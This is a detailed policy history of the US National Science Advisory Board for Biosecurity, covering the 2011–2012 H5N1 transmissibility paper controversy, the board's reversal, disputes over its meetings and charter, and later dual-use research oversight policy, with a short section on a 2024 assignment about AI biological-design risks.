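These pressures operated at once, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. The 2005 milk paper offers a partial comparison. *Proceedings* had joined the same declaration but still published that paper over HHS's objection, and its authors had no federal money to lose. The declaration alone was therefore not enough to make a journal give way, and the most likely explanation for 2011 is that HHS backed the board and the authors depended on NIH. But the journals had only delayed publication. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, so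 they never had to choose between printing a permanently redacted paper and defying the government.

### The research moratorium

Flu researchers also made a concession that the board had not formally recommended. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research could continue.

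Board members had discussed a pause on the broad communication of results. They compared the moment to the 1970s, when biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in California. The flu researchers instead paused their experiments, which also dealt with the risk of a laboratory accident while the pause lasted. In their announcement, they defended the work as safe and important, and presented the pause as time for governments and scientists to find "the best solutions for opportunities and challenges that stem from the work".

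The voluntary pause couldn't bind researchers who hadn't signed it. But NIH, the CDC and other US agencies that conducted or funded such research said they would abide by it too, so researchers who hadn't signed would have had trouble getting American funding for these experiments.

The pause also lasted much longer than the signatories had first announced. They extended it by almost eight months, and three of the leading researchers then argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming the work. In January 2013, a year after the first announcement, the 39 original signatories and one more declared the pause over.

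## Why did the board reverse itself in March 2012?

On 30 March 2012 the NSABB recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the two bird flu papers with their data and methods, four months after it had unanimously asked the journals to withhold most of that information. The change had more than one cause. Fouchier had made clear that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than board members had believed. Officials had also told the board that they could not arrange to show the details only to selected scientists, so members who still preferred redaction had to choose between full publication and none.

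### The meeting of 29 and 30 March

HHS called the meeting and closed it to the public. It asked the board to assess how someone might misuse the revised manuscripts, weigh the risks and benefits of communicating the results, and recommend how much to communicate. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board's own account of the meeting, members read the new drafts and discussed them with the authors. They also heard from public health officials, flu experts, journal editors, security experts and people who oversaw H5N1 research, some of them from abroad. The board also considered two kinds of secret evidence, unpublished data on the virus in the field and a classified security briefing.

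All 18 voting members recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's, 12 recommended communicating the data, methods and conclusions, "but not as currently written", and six recommended withholding them. The board wanted several scientific clarifications before publication. It also asked Fouchier not to add any information that would help someone build a virus that was both highly pathogenic (causing severe disease) and able to spread through the air between mammals. So the board still thought that some results should not be published, but the majority had decided that Fouchier's were not among them.

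The majority thought the papers would not let anyone do harm in the near term. It also thought the data might help health officials recognise dangerous changes in natural viruses and choose which vaccines to stockpile. Withholding the data, it believed, could damage the international cooperation that flu preparedness depends on. The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about how soon someone could misuse Fouchier's paper, and doubted that the benefits would arrive soon.

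In their January statement, members had argued mainly from how bad the worst case could be. In March the majority asked whether the data were "immediately enabling", which depends on how soon and how easily someone could use them. A paper can pass that test even if its worst case is still terrible.

### How sick the ferrets became

In the January statement, reprinted by the National Academies, members wrote that one of the new viruses had gained the ability to spread between mammals and was still highly pathogenic. In March the majority wrote that the viruses in the revised papers did not appear to have both properties. This mattered because a virus that spreads but rarely makes its host very ill is much less useful to an attacker.

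The correction came largely from Fouchier. At a conference in Washington at the end of February, he said that ferrets that caught the virus from other ferrets' coughs and sneezes did not die or become severely ill, according to GBH's *Expert panel to give controversial bird flu research a second look* (2012). The virus could kill them if researchers gave them a high dose directly. He also said that the virus did not spread like a pandemic or seasonal flu virus, although he had reportedly claimed otherwise in Malta five months earlier.

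*Science* asked Fouchier about the discrepancy and got no answer. All seven board members it contacted said the clarifications had not, at first sight, changed their views, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Surprising twist in debate over lab-made H5N1*. They had not yet studied the revised manuscripts, so some may have changed their minds later that month, but the news about the ferrets alone had evidently not persuaded them.

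The dissenters were also unpersuaded by the revised paper. They thought Fouchier's modified viruses appeared to be as pathogenic as the H5N1 strain he had started with, which was known to cause severe disease in people. Both sides had read the same manuscript but disagreed about what it showed. Even if they had agreed about the ferrets, the viruses might have affected people differently.

NIH officials denied that the board was reconsidering its old advice. Fauci said that NIH still supported the 2011 recommendation as it applied to the original manuscripts and wanted the board to look at new ones. This was accurate, but it also let NIH avoid calling the first recommendation a mistake. The revised papers still contained the kind of detail that the board had asked the journals to omit.

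### Field data and security briefings

The unpublished field data bore instead on the benefits of publication. If natural viruses were already acquiring some of the changes found in the laboratories, a list of those changes might help health officials decide which outbreaks to worry about. Kawaoka thought this had influenced the board. He told *Nature* that his team had been able to explain how little circulating viruses would need to change (Butler and Ledford, *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*).

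Nobody outside the meeting could check this at the time because the data were confidential. Fouchier said his paper and another forthcoming study would explain part of the data. Even the majority described the benefits as potential and wrote that more research was needed "to validate these ideas".

The dissenters pointed out that the existing surveillance system could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread, so knowing what to look for would not help much. Natural viruses might also evolve differently from the laboratory ones, and officials who concentrated on the published changes could miss the ones that mattered. The information might still have been useful, but these points suggest that the public would have to wait for most of the benefit, while any added risk would begin on the day of publication.

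An outsider cannot tell whether the classified briefing gave members a good reason to worry less, because the findings do not include what the briefers concluded about any attacker. Osterholm, one of the dissenters, wrote that the briefing was "useless" and ignored the possibility of irresponsible scientists repeating the experiments without proper precautions. NIH replied that many members had found it "thorough and helpful".

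### The World Health Organization meeting

The World Health Organization (WHO) had brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February to discuss the same papers. They included the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Participants read both the full and the redacted versions under tight security. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers and that, from a public health perspective, full disclosure was preferable. But they wanted a plan for explaining the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety first.

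Some participants raised the familiar objection that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the authors had removed. The group also saw no practical way to share the details confidentially with approved laboratories around the world.

The organisers of the WHO meeting had asked participants to leave the broader social debate aside and find practical solutions for access to the results and storage of the viruses, so the meeting was not really a second opinion on the risk of misuse. Cohen (2012), in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, described the group as mainly influenza researchers. A panel with more security specialists might have given a different answer. Keim, the board's acting chair, attended and was "disappointed" with the result, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

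Still, Fauci cited the meeting's recommendations, along with the clarified data, as his reason for asking the board to meet again. The meeting also made redaction more diplomatically damaging. Under an agreement that WHO members had adopted in 2011 after years of negotiation, countries with dangerous flu viruses share samples, and recipients share the benefits. If the United States kept the results of such research from the countries where people were catching H5N1, those countries would have less reason to send more samples. The board's majority wrote that the perception that results were being withheld could undermine valuable collaborations. This is a good argument for giving those countries the information, but not necessarily for giving it to everyone.

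### Why the board lost the option of redaction

The 2011 recommendation had depended on a system for sharing the details with people who needed them, but no such system existed. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said the government had led members to believe that it could share them. At the March meeting, officials told members that legal and security obstacles made this impossible, according to GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012).

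Part of the trouble came from export control law, which covers some information as well as equipment. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while researchers share the results freely. Once the researchers agreed to limit access to a few legitimate readers, as the board wanted, they lost the exemption. American and Dutch controls then both applied, which made it harder for those readers to get the papers. Even the board needed special licences to let foreign experts at its own meeting read the manuscripts, and the experts had to return their paper copies.

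John Holdren, who directed the White House science office, described the same difficulty as "serious legal and procedural hurdles" in a letter to a congressman on 9 April. He explained that the government had never needed such a system because the board had never before recommended withholding part of a paper. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) summarises the letter.

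Once redaction with controlled access was no longer an option, members could reverse their votes without changing their minds about the danger. A member who preferred redaction to full publication, and full publication to no publication, would have voted for redaction in November and for publication in March. The 12 votes for publishing Fouchier's paper therefore show only that 12 members preferred publishing it to suppressing it, and those members may still have favored redaction.

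But this cannot explain why the 12 ranked the remaining options as they did, since a member who feared the paper enough could have voted to suppress it. The clarified data and the promise of better surveillance probably mattered most here, because they made full publication look tolerable. In its findings, the board presented the missing system mainly as a problem for future cases and urged the government to build one quickly. Someone who read only those findings might not realise how much the lack of a system had constrained the vote.

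Members also had a new federal policy to consider. On 29 March, the first day of the meeting, the government released rules that required its agencies to review certain research for dual-use risks. Keim said the policy affected his own view of the papers. In National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, he said their danger had always depended on "the thought of what comes next". If agencies could catch the next risky experiment early, publishing these two papers would set a less worrying precedent. However, the policy did not make the papers themselves safer, and the board voted only a day after its release.

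Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought the research should not have been funded, saw the reversal as a practical decision. He said that much of the information was already public and that the rest would probably leak. The board did not give this as a reason, but the possibility of a leak would have weakened the case for withholding the information.

### Was the meeting one-sided?

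On 12 April Osterholm sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official the board reported to. He had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper and against publishing Fouchier's. He wrote that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred" and gave a one-sided picture of the risks and benefits. He thought officials had been more interested in getting the government out of a dilemma than in a careful analysis, but he did not allege a sinister motive.

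Someone leaked the letter, and *Science* published it the next day. Patterson replied on 25 April that there was "no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee" (660 CityNews, *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies*, 2012). NIH at first refused to give journalists her reply, then released it in May after sending it to Congress. The table sets out the main points of dispute as they appear in two 2012 articles from CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's research centre publishes: *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* and *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*.

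| Osterholm's complaint | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research themselves. | Board members are impartial experts, and they discussed this question at length. |
| Nobody from front-line surveillance of H5N1 in animals spoke. | An Agriculture Department official and a senior WHO official had that expertise. |
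| NIH did not invite senior flu researchers with other views, although he had tried to have them heard. | NIH received no names from him, and he did not comment on the draft agenda. |
| The security briefing was incomplete. | Officials from several agencies gave it and answered questions thoughtfully. |
| The government had put off the hard policy questions. | The board had a narrow task, and work on the wider policy was continuing. |

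Patterson's procedural point is fair. NIH had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March, eight days before the meeting, so Osterholm had a chance to object in writing. She added that he had presented some of the supposedly missing views himself. The two accounts conflict on whether he had proposed other speakers, and the published record does not show which is correct.

Osterholm had the stronger argument about conflicts of interest. The board included microbiologists, but it relied on outside specialists to explain how hard the experiments were to repeat, and those specialists wanted to continue doing similar work. Osterholm quoted an unnamed flu virologist who feared "a rush to judgment for full publication" among colleagues, according to Pandemic Information News' *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012). NIH could easily have heard from one or two such people.

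The absence of surveillance experts also mattered, because better surveillance was one of the majority's main reasons for the reversal. Osterholm reported that officials at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health had told him the data would not fundamentally change surveillance in most affected countries without major new resources. A WHO executive and an American agriculture official could speak about surveillance in general, but they were less well placed to contradict people who dealt with infected poultry in those countries every day.

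None of this proves that NIH fixed the result, because the agenda could have leaned one way without any bad faith. NIH had paid for both studies, Fauci had publicly described the clarifications as substantial before the meeting, and the board's rules let NIH choose the agenda. Officials in that position would naturally think first of the flu researchers they already knew. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge on the board who also voted against Fouchier's paper, said that Osterholm's letter made "very valid points" that deserved serious discussion.

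A different set of speakers might have changed the board's recommendation on Fouchier's paper. The board voted 12 to 6 for publication, so if four of the 12 had voted the other way, it would have recommended withholding the paper by 10 votes to 8.

Osterholm also warned that the government had only postponed the problem. At the meeting, Fouchier had mentioned a result that was not in his manuscript, and Osterholm expected a paper on it to raise the same questions. He predicted that the next such paper would be "the straw that breaks the camel's back" (Maher, *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*). By 2016, the board's charter no longer required it to advise on individual experiments.

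### Why the two votes differed

Most of the explanations for the reversal apply equally to both papers. When members considered each one, they had the same WHO conclusions, the same new policy and the same news that selective sharing was impossible, and they had heard the same speakers, so those factors alone don't explain why the votes on the two papers differed.

The six dissenters wrote that Kawaoka's data were less immediately enabling because his team had used less virulent strains. Fouchier's virus, as they read the evidence, was both transmissible and dangerous. They therefore accepted full publication of Kawaoka's paper, which the board had wanted to redact, but were willing to suppress Fouchier's completely. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that NIH or the flu researchers had simply worn the board down. It also makes it unlikely that the dissenters were hostile to this kind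 of research as such.

The majority's reasons are harder to infer from the votes. A member who found the new evidence convincing and a member who gave in only because there was no alternative would both have voted to publish each paper. GBH reported that the loss of selective sharing was a big reason, Keim pointed to the new policy, and the findings emphasise the data. Each explanation probably applies to some of the 12.

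The split also gave HHS more freedom than it had in December, when the board's advice was unanimous. The secretary could have cited the six experts who thought the paper dangerous and sided with them, but the department took the majority's view.

### Publication and the Dutch export licence

On 20 April Francis Collins, the NIH director, announced that he and Kathleen Sebelius, the HHS secretary, agreed with the board and had informed the journals. They drew on the board's reasoning that the papers would help surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in the first week of May.

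Fouchier could not yet send his revised manuscript to *Science*, because the Dutch government required him to get an export licence first. In a letter to parliament on 7 March, the Dutch health minister had written that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union needed a licence. The requirement comes from EU law on goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, which exempts basic scientific research. Fouchier claimed the exemption, but he had weakened his case by also promoting the study's practical value for surveillance, vaccines and drugs, and the ministry in charge of exports rejected the claim.

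In mid-April Fouchier vowed to submit the paper without a licence. He reasoned that *Science* had a constitutional right to print whatever it received, so the Dutch government could not stop publication once he submitted it. But a ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He soon applied for the licence under protest.

The Dutch government granted the licence on 27 April, four days after officials met scientists and security experts in The Hague. The government's announcement cited the NSABB's advice and the American decision to follow it, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). Fouchier said it would have been strange for the government to refuse after that. *Science* published the paper in June, according to Pandemic Information News' *Flu Researcher Ron Fouchier Loses Legal Fight Over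 H5N1 Studies* (2013).

The Dutch minister had the binding authority that the NSABB lacked. In 2011 the board had to rely on authors and editors to cooperate, which they did reluctantly. The minister could make it a crime to submit a paper without a licence, and an angry scientist who had promised never to apply for one applied within about ten days. Yet the minister's officials relied partly on the board's non-binding recommendation when they decided how to use that power.

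This power had awkward limits. Fouchier had already described his results at the conference in Malta without a licence. The controls applied to exports from the European Union, so a paper in a Dutch journal might not have needed a licence, even though readers everywhere would have seen it within days. The controls were also meant to stop the spread of weapons, and officials used them because they had no other legal means of controlling the paper.

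Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because the centre had already received its licence and so had nothing to sue over. The appeal court did not decide whether the government had the right to require one. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch researcher on biosecurity policy, said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that scientists generally assumed they still had to apply for a licence.

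Van der Bruggen had also worked on a proposal from the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences for a permanent commission to advise scientists on such research. The Dutch government rejected it in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices already had enough expertise. He objected that both offices were part of the government and therefore not independent.

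## Why has the board gone years without meeting?

The NSABB meets when NIH calls it, and NIH has often gone a long time without asking it anything. The board met every year until November 2012, eight months after the second vote on the bird flu papers. Since then it has had five gaps of 21 months or more, including the current one.

### The meeting record

The table combines NIH's list of the board's meetings, as of 1 September 2026, with an older NSABB list that ends in March 2012. It leaves out public consultations and workshops.

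| Year | Meetings of the full board |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 30 June–1 July; 29 September (closed); 21 November |
| 2006 | 30 March; 13 July; 25 October |
| 2007 | 31 January (closed security briefing); 19 April |
| 2008 | 27–28 February; 10 December |
| 2009 | 29 April; 27 May (by telephone); 3 December |
| 2010 | 19 October |
| 2011 | 23 June; 15 December (by telephone) |
| 2012 | 29–30 March (closed); 27 November |
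| 2013 | None |
| 2014 | 22 October; 25 November |
| 2015 | 5 May; 28 September |
| 2016 | 7 January; 24 May; 4 November |
| 2017 | 11 May (by telephone) |
| 2018–2019 | None |
| 2020 | 23 January |
| 2021 | None |
| 2022 | 28 February; 21 September |
| 2023 | 27 January |
| 2024 | 21 November |
| 2025 to 1 September 2026 | None listed |

NIH's current list omits the two closed sessions and the March 2012 meeting on bird flu. A count of meetings also misses some of the board's work. Members settled their first recommendation on the bird flu papers by email and conference call in November 2011, and neither list shows a meeting that month. The full board met by telephone on 15 December, five days before NIH announced the recommendation, but the materials posted for that meeting dealt with codes of conduct, a teaching module and international outreach.

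These omissions are too small to explain the long gaps.

| Gap | Length | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 to January 2020 | 32 months | None known |
| January 2020 to February 2022 | 25 months | The COVID-19 pandemic |
| November 2012 to October 2014 | 23 months | Waiting for a new federal policy; no need for the board |
| January 2023 to November 2024 | 22 months | None known |
| November 2024 to at least September 2026 | 21 months or more | None known |

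Before November 2012, the board had never gone 11 months without meeting. The five gaps in the table make up about three-quarters of the time since then.

Under its 2012, 2016 and 2024 charters, the board was expected to hold two or three meetings each fiscal year (October to September). NIH's list shows two or more meetings in only four of the 14 fiscal years from 2013 to 2026, and none in six.

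### November 2012 to October 2014

Members did not know why the meetings had stopped. Paul Keim, the former acting chair, said in CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board* that the government had "mothballed the NSABB for essentially 2 years". David Relman complained that the board had been "ignored and in essence, silenced" while the science advanced quickly and important questions remained unresolved.

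The board's chair, Samuel Stanley, told CIDRAP News that the board had been waiting for a federal policy on how universities should oversee dual-use research of concern. He had originally expected the policy as much as a year earlier. James Roth, a veterinary scientist on the board, had no complaint about the lack of meetings. He thought the board's work was "finished for a while" because the government still had big recommendations to act on.

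The dates fit Stanley's account. The government issued the policy in September 2014, and the board met the following month. But some members also wanted to discuss how to weigh the benefits of gain-of-function experiments against the risk that a virus would escape, and that discussion did not depend on the policy. Michael Osterholm told Reuters that NIH had scheduled three telephone meetings on this with interested members and cancelled each one at the last minute without giving a reason. NIH replied that the board had not met because nobody needed it to, and did not comment on the cancelled calls.

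When the board finally met on 22 October 2014, HHS gave it almost the same question. According to the NSABB minutes, the department wanted advice on how to design studies of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, and then a general approach to evaluating proposed experiments. In July, NIH had planned to use the autumn meeting to discuss educational materials for the new policy, a much less contentious topic.

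Several laboratory accidents had changed the politics. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had mishandled anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and old vials of smallpox had turned up in a government laboratory. Days before the October meeting, the White House paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Stanley had said in July that the plan to reconvene the board had nothing to do with the accidents. That may well be true of the decision to meet, but the accidents clearly influenced the board's new assignment.

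So NIH's claim that nobody needed the board is hard to accept, because the board's members had found a question worth asking and the government asked the same question as soon as officials wanted an answer.

### The replacement of 11 members

On 13 July 2014, Mary Groesch, the NIH official who was the board's executive director, emailed 11 of its 23 voting members to tell them that their replacements had been approved and their service was ending. She suggested that they might welcome the news, since they had all served years past their first terms.

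NIH called the change routine. The 11 were the last of the original members from 2005, and NIH had extended their terms several times. The most recent extension ran until NIH found replacements, but no later than 2015. Roth estimated that he had served about nine years, although his term was originally three. Stanley said the search for new members had begun 18 months to two years earlier, well before the accidents.

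Critics saw the dismissals as an attempt to get rid of experienced people who asked awkward questions. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who had opposed funding the bird flu research, told Reuters there was "no serious doubt" that NIH intended to eliminate review of gain-of-function research on potential pandemic pathogens. Republican members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the NIH director on 28 July asking about the "rationale and motives behind the dismissals". Relman had "some suspicion" that members' positions had played a part, but said he had no objective evidence. Keim said, "They did not target us for our views."

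The list of departing members supports Keim. It includes Osterholm and Relman, who were openly critical of NIH, but also Roth, who thought the break reasonable, and Keim himself. All 11 had joined when the board began. An official trying to remove critics would have had no particular reason to include Roth, and would probably have picked a different group.

NIH still deserves some of the blame. It said in its statement that it normally replaces only part of the board at a time, so that some members remember earlier work. Keim said a few members should have left each year, but that none had left in the previous two years. Because NIH put off the changes, the board lost nearly half its members at once, just before its hardest assignment since the bird flu papers.

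NIH also let the old members go before the new ones could vote. At the October meeting, 11 incoming members took part without a vote because their appointments were not final. Under the charter, NIH could have kept some of the experienced members on until the new appointments were final.

### Did NIH take away the board's power to review experiments?

Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today's Biosecurity Challenges?*, a blog post from July 2014, made the related accusation that NIH had removed the duty to review individual experiments from the board's charter in April 2012, after the bird flu review had embarrassed the agency. The table compares the charter HHS approved in March 2008 with the one it filed on 7 April 2012.

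| Subject | March 2008 | April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | To provide "advice, guidance, and leadership" on oversight of dual-use research | To provide the same "as requested" |
| Individual experiments | Review them and give guidance if they are novel or especially complex | No such duty |
| Referrals from university biosafety committees | Advise on which experiments they should refer to the board, and how | No such duty |
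| Proposals that a university committee has refused | Answer institutions that want further advice | No such duty |
| Policy on conducting research | Advise on national policies | Advise on policies "as requested" |
| Policy on publishing research | Advise on national policies | Advise on policies |
| Select agent programme | No specific duty | Advise "as requested" |
| Other issues | As the HHS secretary directs | As the HHS secretary directs |
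| Meetings | "at least twice a year" | "approximately two times within a fiscal year" |
| Estimated yearly cost, without staff | $382,986 | $152,798 |
| Estimated staff support | 2.9 person-years | 4.0 person-years |

Pandora Report was right that the review duty had disappeared. Holohan's slides for the board, *NSABB Structure and Operations*, show that this duty had been part of the board's charge from early on. The phrase "as requested" had also been added since 2008, and because HHS put it in the general statement of purpose, it arguably covered everything the board did. Reuters was wrong to report in 2014 that the charter required two meetings a year. The charter did require two in 2008, but by 2012 the number was only an estimate.

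The claim about motive is much weaker, because another charter came between these two. NIH (2010) announced that it had renewed the charter on 7 April 2010 but did not print the text. That version was in force when the bird flu papers reached the board. HHS may have dropped the review duty then, more than a year before anyone outside the laboratories knew about the experiments.

Several signs suggest that many of the tasks in the board's 2012 charter are older than the charter itself. The board's agenda for December 2009 had an item called "New Tasks for the NSABB", according to the NSABB minutes. *The Dual Use Research Issue and the National Science Advisory Board* (Lewis, 2011) described the latest tasks, as of March 2011, as codes of conduct, outreach, work with journal editors and similar general projects. Several of these reappear in the 2012 charter. An undated NSABB question-and-answer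 page has a task list very close to the charter's but mentions neither the bird flu review nor the federal policy of March 2012, so it was probably written before both.

The wording of the 2012 charter also suggests that HHS copied at least part of the list from 2010. The list included advice on "personnel reliability" among people who handle select agents, but the board had finished its report on that subject in 2009 and moved on to what Lewis called a "culture of responsibility". Someone writing a fresh list in 2012 would probably have used the newer phrase.

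The health secretary signed the 2012 charter on 4 April, the week the old one was due to expire, so the date isn't suspicious, even though the board had voted on the revised papers five days earlier. The charter can't have been a reply to Osterholm's letter accusing NIH of a one-sided meeting, which he sent on 12 April.

The documents indicate that HHS dropped the duty between March 2008 and April 2012, probably before the bird flu dispute. A change in 2012 is still possible, and only the 2010 text could settle the question.

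The practical effect is also debatable. The secretary could still request a review, as the page of questions and answers explains. The change removed a standing duty that members could point to and a route by which a university could seek the board's advice. Losing the route seems to have mattered little, since Keim had counted six reviews by the end of 2011 and the total was still six in 2016.

### The later gaps

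The longest gap began after the meeting of 11 May 2017, which was only a telephone call, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) Meeting*. The board still helped plan a government workshop that September, for universities, on the policy it had waited for in 2014. There is no sign of further activity until January 2020.

No official explanation for this gap is known, but it came after the board had finished its recommendations on gain-of-function research in May 2016 and the White House had issued the P3CO guidance in January 2017. Much the same happened after the board approved its next big report in January 2023. The government then worked on a new policy, released it in 2024, and called the board back that November with a task based on it. This pattern fits Roth's view that the board had nothing to do while the government worked on its advice.

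The 25 months from January 2020 are different because the chair gave a reason for them. Gerald Parker told the board in February 2022 that it had paused its activities so that members could put COVID-19 first. This explains 2020 well, since many members worked in infectious disease or public health, but it is less convincing for the whole period. The board had met by telephone in 2009, 2011 and 2017, and the meeting that ended the gap was a one-hour video call, according to NIH's *Office of the Director, National Institutes of Health Notice of Meeting* (2022). The call was scheduled to review the board's assignment and discuss the next steps, and members could probably have made time for a similar one in 2021.

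### How NIH controls the board's calendar

NIH calls the board's meetings, so the board normally doesn't meet unless officials have an assignment for it. Because NIH doesn't have to explain why it hasn't called a meeting, an outsider can't easily tell whether officials have no questions for the board or would rather not hear its answers. In 2014, even board members disagreed about which was the reason.

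One can reasonably argue that officials should decide whether the board meets, since meetings held only to satisfy a charter would waste members' time. HHS told Reuters that the government assesses what advice it needs and adjusts a board's duties to match.

But NIH pays for much of the research that the board might criticize. Greg Koblentz, a biodefense expert at George Mason University, told Reuters that an advisory body ideally should not depend on or report to the organisation it oversees. When the telephone calls were cancelled, for example, the board could not meet to adopt its members' views on gain-of-function research, so NIH did not need to reject them.

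A published schedule would not change this by itself. In September 2008, the board's website listed four sets of dates for 2009, apparently for meetings. The board met three times that year, but not on any of those dates.

Renewing the charter doesn't commit NIH to a meeting either. According to NIH's *Notice of Charter Renewal* (2014), the agency renewed the charter on 7 April 2014 after determining that the board was in the public interest. By then the board had not met for 16 months, and it did not meet for another six.

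The board has usually resumed meeting because officials above NIH, the agency that runs it, asked for its advice. The White House started the review of gain-of-function research that the board joined in 2014. In 2022 White House officials attended the first meeting after the pandemic pause, and the White House science office and the National Security Council formally asked the board to evaluate the policies on dual-use research. NIH has found it harder to leave the board idle when the White House wants its advice.

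### The November 2024 assignment and the board since 2025

On 21 November 2024 the board met online to receive a new assignment on biological research done with computers. CITI Program's *Upcoming NSABB Meeting on Biosecurity and Biotechnology Policy* summarises the agenda as introductory remarks, the assignment and a discussion of next steps.

The government wanted the board to find ways to identify and reduce the risks from computer experiments, large biological datasets and AI models, including tools that design biological molecules. Its main concern was that these could help someone design a virus with the potential to cause a pandemic, or an entirely new biological agent. It also wanted to preserve as much of the research's benefit as possible.

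In September 2026, NIH still listed the full assignment under current working group activities. The board was to consider how to test whether an AI model can help with dangerous biological tasks, and how likely it is to do so. It was also to consider safeguards for models already in use, such as checks on customers' identities, and how scientists should share risky models and datasets. One option was "structured access", in which people use a model through a controlled service without getting a copy of it.

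This would have been difficult for the board even with regular meetings. The 2024 charter lists more than twenty suggested fields for members, including plant health, food production and export controls, but not computer science. The secretary could still appoint AI specialists, but none of the five voting members on NIH's page in September 2026 worked mainly in AI.

The board also received the AI assignment two months before a change of administration. Levinson became chair just before the change, and no later appointment to the board is known. As of 1 September 2026, NIH's page listed no further meeting, no report on the assignment and no renewed charter.

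The page may be out of date, and a working group could have met in private. A full meeting would be harder to miss, because the law requires public notice even for closed meetings. If the board has not met, it had gone about 20 months without a meeting when the Administration released its July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research.

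## How much of the board's policy advice became policy?

The government turned much of the board's policy advice into policy, but took from eight months to more than seven years to do so. The resulting policies tended to keep the board's definitions and procedures but cover less research than the board had proposed. Events outside the board, such as the bird flu dispute and a run of laboratory accidents, strongly influenced when officials acted.

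### The 2007 oversight framework

In June 2007 the board proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research. Scientists would assess whether their own projects could be misused, and their universities would review any that raised concern, perhaps through existing biosafety committees. The board also asked the federal government to write guidelines, introduce a code of conduct and work out how to communicate sensitive results, including through restricted publication.

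In a letter, university groups including the AAU (2008) complained that the draft proposal included penalties for noncompliance but no criteria for compliance. They feared that scientists unsure of their legal liability would abandon useful research, or report so many harmless projects that important work would be delayed.

They had a point, because nobody had found a workable definition of the research in question. Wolinetz (2024), in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*, told a Senate committee that experts had argued for years without agreeing on one. Every version seemed either to catch too many low-risk studies or to miss some dangerous ones. (Carrie Wolinetz is a former NIH official whose job included running the NSABB, so she knows this history well but is not a neutral judge of the board's importance.)

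The government adopted no general policy on dual-use research for almost five years. Scientific American attributed the delay to resistance from scientists who didn't want cumbersome new procedures.

The first policy came out on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting to reconsider the bird flu papers. The U.S. government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) required funding agencies to search their current and proposed projects for work that involved at least one of 15 agents and at least one of seven kinds of experiment. The agencies then had to decide which of these projects were dual-use research of concern (DURC) and agree with the researchers on ways to reduce the risk, such as a different experimental design or stricter security. If that was not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research, or refuse or withdraw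 funding.

The government took its definition of DURC from the board but narrowed the threat it covered to a "significant threat with broad potential consequences". The policy also referred agencies to the board's 2007 framework for help assessing risks.

But the government left out the first stage of the board's system, review by scientists and their universities. It also limited the policy to 15 agents and toxins that were already under the select agent regulations, so a scientist who worked with anything else could ignore it. Wolinetz criticised this as an invitation to "checkbox compliance", although she thought having to comply with a rule had made scientists more alert to misuse than decades of debate had. Keim objected that the policy did not require review by anyone without a stake in the research.

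The bird flu dispute almost certainly explains the timing, but officials were probably already working on a policy when the dispute gave them a reason to finish it. The papers had reached the board only five and a half months before the policy came out, and Wolinetz describes a long process of negotiation between agencies.

The policy on university review took longer still. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a draft in February 2013 and summarised the 38 responses in its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014). Of the 18 comments on whether to widen the scope, 11 favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one. One commenter suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research that might have one of the seven effects. The office kept the list because many universities had never reviewed research for misuse.

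The US government released the final policy on 24 September 2014 and gave universities a year to prepare. Institutions with federal life sciences funding had to start reviewing research on the 15 agents in September 2015, more than eight years after the board had proposed local review.

The White House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise*, a post announcing the policy, mentions the recent accidents at government laboratories. Those accidents cannot be the reason for the policy, since the draft predates them by more than a year, but they may have sped up its release.

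### The 2014 funding pause

The U.S. government (2014) announced on 17 October that it would pause new funding for certain gain-of-function research. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible between mammals through the air. Agencies could still fund most tests on natural viruses, and the head of an agency could grant an exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security. Officials asked scientists who already had funding for the covered research to pause it voluntarily.

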